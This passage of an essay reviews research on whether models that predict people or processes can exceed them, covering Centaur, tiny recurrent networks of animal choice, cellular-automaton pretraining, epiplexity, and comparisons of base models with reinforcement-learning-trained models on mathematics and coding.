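Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. They collected data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices. In many of these experiments, participants chose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers rewrote each session as text, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses, and called the result Centaur. The loss counted only the tokens that recorded a choice, and the fine-tuning added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's.

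They then compared Centaur's loss with that of the original Llama and of specialised cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task:

| What the models had to predict | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
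| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, Centaur typically gave a new participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Random guessing among three options has a loss of 1.10, so the cognitive model was hardly better than chance in the three-option task. The training data contained tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three.

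Centaur's other abilities mostly came from Llama. Binz and colleagues report that its results on general machine-learning benchmarks remained stable after fine-tuning, with improvements on some, so learning to predict people's choices did not change its general capabilities much. When Centaur played one of the slot machine tasks by itself, it scored an average of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, as one would expect of a good imitator that samples from its own probabilities.

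Centaur also reproduced a human limitation. In one study, participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent in simple economic games. Centaur predicted the people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agent's 35% of the time. The original participants were also better at predicting people.

Centaur was more useful as a benchmark for theories. In one experiment, people chose between two products using four expert ratings. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the theory that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This theory predicted choices better than the three in the original study, but much worse than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues found that, in the choices only Centaur had predicted well, people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. When they changed the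 theory to weigh the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability together, it fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

Researchers had used Centaur to identify which choices a better theory could predict. A cognitive scientist can use such a model without wanting a machine that chooses products as people do. To be useful in this way, the model does not need to be better than people at anything except predicting what people do.

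### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a participant

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, question whether Centaur behaves like a person when it acts on its own. They point out that a very bad model of someone can predict their next choice well. Suppose a participant chooses the left machine 53 times in a row and then the right machine 47 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But a robot that follows this rule will choose its first machine forever, because it never sees the participant switch.

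They tested Centaur on a task of this type. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the two swap without warning. People and animals notice within several trials and switch. Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it switched less clearly. In some runs it stayed with the original machine to the end. Llama, the worse predictor, behaved more like the source. (The source here was a standard mathematical model of learning, and not a group of people, so this comparison is only indirectly about human behaviour.)

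The other two tests did use human data. People explore more when they have many turns left, because they have more time to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect when it played alone, even though the task was in its training data. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, participants have to notice when an unstated rule changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

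Binz and colleagues had used the same exploration task as evidence that Centaur does behave like people. They compared average scores and an estimate of how much each player valued information, while Namazova's group tracked how often players chose the better machine as their turns ran out. An imitator can match people on one measure of behaviour but differ from them on another.

Some critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it proposes no mechanisms of cognition, so it is at best on the way to a unified model of behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about inferring similar cognition from similar behaviour. These objections matter less to someone who only wants artificial participants. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments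 that each used 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers tested the theories on ten experiments with people, and report that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. Centaur's behaviour therefore seems close enough to people's for some purposes, even if Namazova's group is right about where it fails.

### Networks that predict an animal with one or two numbers

Centaur has 70 billion parameters, but far smaller networks can also predict choices. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained a separate network on each subject's choices in simple reward tasks. After each trial, the network receives the subject's last action, what it led to, and whether it earned a reward. The network then updates a few internal numbers, called units, which are its only memory of past trials, and uses them to give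 probabilities for the next choice.

A network with two units best predicted the choices of two monkeys picking between options whose payouts sometimes reversed. Two units were also enough for rats in a slightly more complicated task, and four were enough for mice in a harder version. The networks predicted the animals' choices better than any of more than 30 established models. Predicting people's choices took between 5 and 20 units, probably because their tasks had more options and because people's thinking is richer.

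A monkey's brain does much that these networks don't, but the experiment shows little of it because the animal can only choose one of two options and receive a reward or not. Predicting an agent can therefore be much easier than being that agent if the record covers only a narrow part of its behaviour. A chimpanzee choosing between two paths would be a similar case.

The networks also predicted the animals' choices better than models of an ideal observer, which knows the structure of the task and draws the best possible inference from each reward. Ji-An and colleagues take this as evidence that the animals' behaviour is not optimal. The ideal observer would make better choices than a monkey, but it predicts the monkey's choices less accurately, just as a strong chess engine predicts weak players' moves less accurately than Maia does.

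A two-unit network can perform its one task roughly as its monkey does, but it can do nothing else and has no input for other questions. It is useful mainly because researchers can interpret it. With a one-unit network, they can show the animal's whole strategy in a single graph of how its preference changes after each reward or missed reward. They found patterns that the standard models lacked, such as learning rates that change with the animal's current preference.

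A network trained on a single subject needed between 500 and 3,000 trials before it beat the classical models. To reduce this number, Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on many subjects and then trained each small network to match the large one's probabilities. For one mouse, this cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. The small network learns from fewer trials because it receives these probabilities, called soft labels, and not only the mouse's actual choices.

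### Training on simple, complex and chaotic patterns

Testing whether difficulty itself affects what a network learns requires varying how hard the source is to predict. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, did this with elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 150, for example, turns a cell on if an odd number of those three cells are on. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns on or off to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

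Some rules soon produce a uniform row or a repeating pattern, others produce what looks like noise, and a few produce lasting structures that move and collide. None of the rules contains a skill that a network could copy.

The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each rule they selected, so that it learned to predict the next row from the previous ones. They then froze the network's layers and trained only new input and output layers for other tasks. Two of the tasks were puzzles in which coloured shapes change over time. A third was to find the best move in Nim, a game in which players remove objects from heaps, and a fourth was to predict moves in games between strong chess players. For each task, they calculated how closely the results tracked the complexity of the original patterns:

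| Later task | Measure of success | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 |
| Hard puzzles | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 |
| Nim | Speed of reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 |
| Chess | Final accuracy | 0.44 |

More complex patterns generally produced more useful networks, although the relationship was weak for the harder puzzles and for chess. A straight-line relationship accounts for 15% of the variation for the hard puzzles and 19% for chess (the squared correlations). The puzzle and Nim results measure how quickly a network learned the new task, not how good it eventually became. Nearly all the networks eventually mastered the puzzles.

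Networks trained on some chaotic rules, including rule 150, did poorly on the hard puzzles and chess. Zhang, Patel and colleagues suggest that these patterns may be too random to learn from, and that the best training data are structured but still hard to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, because even in a chaotic automaton the current row determines the next one. A network that learned the eight entries of the rule could predict the next row almost perfectly.

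Networks trained on complex patterns did not seem to use that solution. They paid more attention to earlier rows, although the current row contains all the information they need. The researchers conjecture that this more complicated method is what transfers to other tasks. The attention scores are consistent with the conjecture but don't establish it, since a network can attend to earlier rows without making much use of them.

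When the researchers shuffled the rows of each pattern into a random order, the networks learned the easy puzzles much more slowly, so the way the patterns change over time must be part of what helps. Networks that had learned to predict the next row did better on later tasks than those that had learned to predict five rows ahead, even though predicting further ahead is harder by any ordinary standard.

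### Epiplexity

The chaotic rules show that a measure of difficulty has to distinguish patterns that a network can learn from those that only look like noise to it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose such a measure. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

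P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the expected total surprise that remains when the program predicts the data. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the data's *epiplexity*. The surprise that remains is the *time-bounded entropy*.

Suppose the data consist of a million bits, and only three programs can run within the time limit:

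| Program | Length in bits | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every bit a 50% chance | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Knows the main patterns | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 |
| Also knows the rare patterns | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

The second program gives the shortest total, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. The third program predicts better, but it is longer by more bits than its better predictions save.

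Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity both depend on how much computation the predictor has, unlike the irreducible loss. In the padded version of rock-paper-scissors, the irreducible loss is zero, but the time-bounded entropy would be about 1.585 bits a move for any predictor that can't break the cipher. The epiplexity would be close to zero, since a very short program can assign each move a probability of one third. Finzi and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the output of secure random number generators.

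Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training networks. The simpler of their two methods plots the loss during training and measures the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss never falls, the network has learned nothing and the area is zero. If the loss drops at once and then stays flat, there was little to learn and the area is small. A long, slow decline gives a large area, because the network keeps learning more structure.

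The network had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps under three cellular automaton rules that are equally short to write down. Under rule 15, which repeats, the loss fell almost immediately, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, which is chaotic, the loss did not fall at all. Under rule 54, which produces moving structures, the loss kept falling slowly, which gave this rule by far the most epiplexity.

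Rule 54 also shows that a stronger predictor may need to learn less. One version of the network could write out the intermediate rows before giving the last one. With enough computation, it suddenly did much better, and its epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because it had learned to apply the short rule 48 times. Networks with too little computation for this had to learn how the moving structures behave. Finzi and colleagues expect such a drop to be unusual in natural data, where simulating the underlying process would take far too much computation.

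### A harder order for the same games

Finzi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether networks learn more when prediction is harder. They trained one network on human chess games written in the usual order, with the moves first and the final position at the end, and another on the same games with the final position first. The first network can work out the final position by following the moves. The second has to predict moves that will lead to a position it has already seen, much as a network that reads "3233" might have to predict its factors, 53 and 61.

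The reversed order gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. The researchers then fine-tuned both networks on two new tasks. The networks did equally well on chess puzzles, which ask for the best move. The network trained on the reversed games was significantly more accurate at judging which side is ahead and by how much. Both training sets contained the same moves by the same players, so the difference can't come from better chess in the training data.

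This result also shows why loss is a poor measure of what a network has learned. The network with the higher loss was more useful, because its task gave it more to learn, along with more that it couldn't predict.

In another experiment, a network learned to infer hidden inputs from outputs, which the program that generated its data never did. The program took a random row of 32 cells and applied rule 30 four times. The network saw the original row with some cells hidden and had to predict the result. If h cells are hidden, there are 2ʰ possible originals, and the loss can't fall below h bits. To reach that minimum, the network has to use the first cells of the result to work out the hidden ones, and then predict the rest.

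The networks reached the floor, but the training they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. As in the factoring example, training can find an ability that the writer never used, but finding it may be impractical when the problem is large enough.

An easier version required less computation. The program generated a sequence of symbols from a table of probabilities, and the network saw only part of the table. The network learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far, although the program itself never estimated anything. Networks that had to combine both methods had higher epiplexity than those that needed only one.

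### What each study counts as difficult

These studies all compare prediction with something else, such as writing, play or learning a new task, but they measure the difficulty of prediction in different ways. Shlegeris and colleagues treat a task as hard if people do it badly. The Centaur study compares its model with existing theories, so choices count as hard to predict if psychologists' models fail to predict them. Ji-An and colleagues count how many numbers a predictor has to remember. Zhang, Patel and colleagues mostly use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct strings in the data, and Finzi and colleagues separate what can be learned from what can't.

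These measures can give completely different results for the same data. People can't predict a long record of fair coin flips better than chance, and the record has high Lempel-Ziv complexity because it contains little repetition. But a predictor needs no memory to do as well as possible on it, and the record's epiplexity is almost zero. A network trained on it would learn nothing.

Of these measures, epiplexity best fits the difficulty claim, but it measures only how much structure a network learns, not whether that structure is useful. A long film of a chimpanzee, for example, might have high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, and the two chess networks did equally well on puzzles.

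In the automata and chess experiments, the researchers also trained the networks further before testing them on new tasks. The results therefore show that harder prediction can prepare a network to learn something else, but they do not show that prediction alone would have taught it. The researchers also did not play their chess networks against the people whose games they had used. The network learned more from the reversed order than from the usual one, but the experiment does not show whether it learned anything those players didn't know.

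## What deployed language models show

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew whom a model had imitated. Nobody has that kind of control over the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train them first to predict human text and then by reinforcement learning, so when one of them solves a problem that no person could, that doesn't show imitation alone would have been enough.

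### Where the strongest models stand

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43. That month, GPT-6 Astra also produced results on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

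These results exceed human ability in different senses. Humans collectively can solve the FrontierMath problems, since the people who wrote them know the answers, but probably no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them. Solving an open problem goes beyond what anyone had done before, but humans might have been able to solve it too, since some open problems have attracted little effort.

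In everyday programming, the advantage is often speed. Liron, a software engineer who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, said in early 2026 that a coding agent had taken thirty minutes to do work he could have done himself in a weekend.

### Comparing a model with itself before reinforcement learning

A base model and the model developers make from it by reinforcement learning share the same initial training on text, so comparing them can show what the later training added. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the answers or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

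They gave both models many attempts at each problem and calculated pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

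| Attempts per problem | Base model's pass@k | Pass@k after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test.

In practice, researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n would include a correct one. If one of four attempts is correct, pass@2 is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs include the correct attempt.

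Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. One of their tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

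On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a published sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of the trained models "remain bounded by those of their base models". Their tables support a slightly weaker claim. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared, three produced models that slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the competition problems, and all six did on an easier test where every score was above 96%. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they suggest that trained and base models often solve about the same number of problems.

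Lucky guesses could also inflate the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check, Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and to 24 of 25 primary-school word problems. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

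They then measured, on only two problems, how much probability the base model gave to solutions written by the trained model. It gave these solutions probabilities at least as high as those of many of its own, so it could plausibly have written them. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

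### Why the range of solved problems can shrink

The training procedure itself explains much of this. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe what happens in GRPO, a common algorithm. It scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

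If one attempt in eight is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.4. Training makes the successful attempt more probable and the failed ones less probable. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all eight 99.2% of the time.

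This explains why reinforcement learning rarely adds solutions to very hard problems, but not why it loses some that the base model had. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the losses to problems the base model solves only occasionally. In the two-problem example, a group of eight attempts at problem B contains no success 85% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model, so the rare solution to B may disappear before training has reinforced it often enough.

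To remedy this, Zhou keeps the model close to the base model on such problems and applies ordinary reinforcement learning where the base model succeeds more often. This improved results over standard training, both with one attempt and with many. So the shrinking is at least partly a fault of the standard method, not an unavoidable effect of training on results.

Cai and colleagues tried to add solutions as well. In each of three rounds, they identified problems that a model solved very rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, had it imitate a teacher's worked solutions to twenty of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Imitating a few examples apparently let the models succeed often enough for the rewards to be informative.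 But because the solutions came from a teacher, the experiment doesn't show that a model could have found them by trial and error.

### How much of the gain is already in the base model

Some researchers have tried to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without using it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a base model sampled in a different way performs about as well as one trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. The method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

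Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of one token at a time. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Let" 40% of the time and always continues in the same way. The other 60% of the time it starts with "So" and chooses equally among six continuations. At a temperature near zero, it starts with "So". Power sampling with an exponent of 4 weights the "Let" answer by 0.4⁴ and each of the six "So" answers by 0.1⁴, so it chooses the "Let" answer 98% of the time. It favours an opening that leads to one very probable answer over a more common opening that leads to many improbable ones.

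Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where they applied power sampling to a base model with four billion parameters. On 500 mathematics problems, it raised the share of correct answers from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On 120 harder AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain. Their test limited answers to 8,192 tokens and covered one configuration, so power sampling might do better with other settings.

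They also ran the base model and its trained version side by side on the AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, except where the two models disagreed about the most probable next token. There the program inserted the trained model's choice:

| Method | Correct in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
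| Model after reinforcement learning | 19.3% |

The inserted tokens made up about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain. That small share may understate their influence, because each inserted token changes everything the base model writes afterwards, and the answers became almost twice as long.

The useful choices were also hard to reduce to a habit. Most of the inserted tokens were ordinary words. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang, Lu and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its score fell to 4.5%.

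With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The combination of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. The choices learned by reinforcement learning can therefore help with problems that the trained model doesn't solve. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning, and that no finite number of attempts reveals everything a model could write.

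*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reaches a mixed conclusion from a smaller model. The base model got 29 word problems wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got them right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, it could already solve all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. However, another 2,000 training steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. The paper treats this as a modest but real gain in reasoning, separate from a much larger improvement in how the model formatted its answers.

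### Building new abilities from old ones

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to combine steps it could already perform, a gain that these comparisons miss. Suppose a problem needs ten correct steps in a row, and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any feasible test to find a solution. If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will solve the problem 35% of the time. Measured by pass@k, this is a new ability, even though the base model could already perform each step.

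Artificial tasks let researchers control which steps a model already knows. In one such task, a model separately learns functions that rearrange or alter a string of letters, then has to apply several in sequence. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning substantially improves a model's ability to combine different numbers of functions.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model only if the model already succeeds sometimes. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models that went straight to reinforcement learning on sequences of four functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A second group first trained on worked examples of combined functions and reached 40% on one version of the task and 48% on another. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to about 50% and 61%. In total, the second group used half as many training tokens as the first.

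*Select and Improve* (2026) tested whether a model could learn a method absent from its training examples. Some models were trained only on solutions that worked forwards from the start of a problem, some only on solutions that worked backwards, and some on both. Reinforcement learning extended what the models had learned on problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine steps. Models trained on both methods also learned which one suited each problem. Models trained on only one showed essentially no improvement on problems that needed the other.

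The results on less artificial mathematics are similar. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved individual skills, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined those skills. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Longer training may change this. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and the gains don't show whether it could have solved the same puzzles with more attempts before the additional training.

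All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most of the problems had a single answer that could be checked automatically. The experiments are good evidence that modest amounts of reinforcement learning mainly make existing abilities reliable, but weaker evidence about GPT-6 Astra, whose developer can afford much more training on longer and more varied tasks.

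### Three views of where the ability comes from

Byrnes thinks language models get "the lion's share of their powers" from imitation. In his conversation with Liron, he relied on a point Christiano had also made, that prediction gives feedback on every token, while training on results gives feedback only once per attempt. Equal spending on the two kinds of training therefore doesn't mean they contribute equally to a model's capabilities.

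He also estimated reinforcement learning's contribution in bits. If a base model finds the trained model's answer within about a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning has supplied only log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits, of selection. By his estimate, pre-training supplies hundreds or thousands of bits, because a randomly initialised network would almost never write a correct answer. He wasn't sure how far to trust studies by researchers outside the companies, who may not know the latest methods.

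Counting bits is a reasonable way to argue that most of the knowledge came from pre-training, but it doesn't measure how useful the later training is. Many of the bits from pre-training go into spelling, grammar and notation, which right and wrong answers both need. Ten bits are enough to pick the one correct attempt out of a thousand, which a user who can't check answers couldn't do. In a long project, a model may also need several bits of better selection at each of a hundred decisions.

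Byrnes used to say that language models would "plateau". He withdrew the word in June 2026 because chess engines improve every year but still can only play chess. He now says that language models, with any amount of today's kind of reinforcement learning, may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that matter. His main example is building a new field without human data, a limit that follows from his argument about continual learning.

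Byrnes admitted to Liron that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can do. He attributes much of their success to the size of the training data. Olympiad problems are supposed to be original, for example, but people have published tens of thousands of them, and the number of techniques is limited. Liron objected that all mathematics is built from a small set of rules, so almost anything counts as similar to something in the data. As with programming, this makes it hard to use success on any particular task as evidence against Byrnes's view.

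Silver and Sutton expect human data to run out as a source of progress. They argue that to go beyond what people know, an agent has to act, observe what happens and learn from that experience. Although Yue and colleagues found that training on results added little, they suggest better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment, and cite Silver and Sutton for the idea. They note that a language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs than a Go program does, so it has to rely on what it learned from people to find any successes at all, and this keeps it close to human solutions.

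Others think models gain a general ability from prediction, which reinforcement learning then directs. The studies of small models mostly fit this view. Byrnes agrees that the ability comes from prediction but disagrees about how far the combination can go. One reader told him that it made little sense to ask whether language models in their original form could reach general intelligence, because the obvious route is to train a base model with reinforcement learning in many varied environments. Byrnes replied that he already counts such training as part of what a language model is, and still expects these models to fall short of general intelligence.

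| View | What it expects | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Continued progress near existing knowledge, failure at building new fields | Models that develop a new field over a long period without human help |
| Silver and Sutton | The largest advances come from experience | Base models that regularly make discoveries without training on results |
| Prediction supplies the general ability | Reinforcement learning makes broad use of what the base model can already do | Trained models whose key steps the base model almost never produces |

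### What would separate the views

A base model that made a discovery absent from its training data would be strong evidence that imitation can take a system beyond what people know. Researchers could give the model a problem that was open when its training text was collected, sample a million attempts, and check them with a proof-checking program. By selecting among the attempts, the checker would contribute at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, of information, and the rest of the proof would have to come from the model. The training text would have to exclude solutions written by models trained with reinforcement learning, or the base model might be imitating those.

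Success would be hard to reconcile with a strong version of Silver and Sutton's view, but not with their own more qualified wording. It would not refute Byrnes, who told Liron that a language model might well come up with a single new mathematical concept. He doubts that it could then build a field around the concept, and he proposes a much harder test of that. Millions of models would spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world and no new human data. Humanity went from no writing to modern science under roughly those conditions. A practical version would have to be much smaller, such as a year's work on a subject that nobody outside the box had studied.

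If the base model failed to find a proof, researchers would still not know whether reinforcement learning had supplied a new idea or only made a long chain of familiar steps reliable. A company whose finished model has solved an open problem could test this by giving the base model the first part of the finished model's proof, sampling the next step many times, and repeating this at each point in the proof. If the base model found every step within a few dozen attempts, the ideas were already available from prediction. If it never found one of the steps in millions of attempts, that step would be a good candidate for something the finished model had learned from reinforcement learning.
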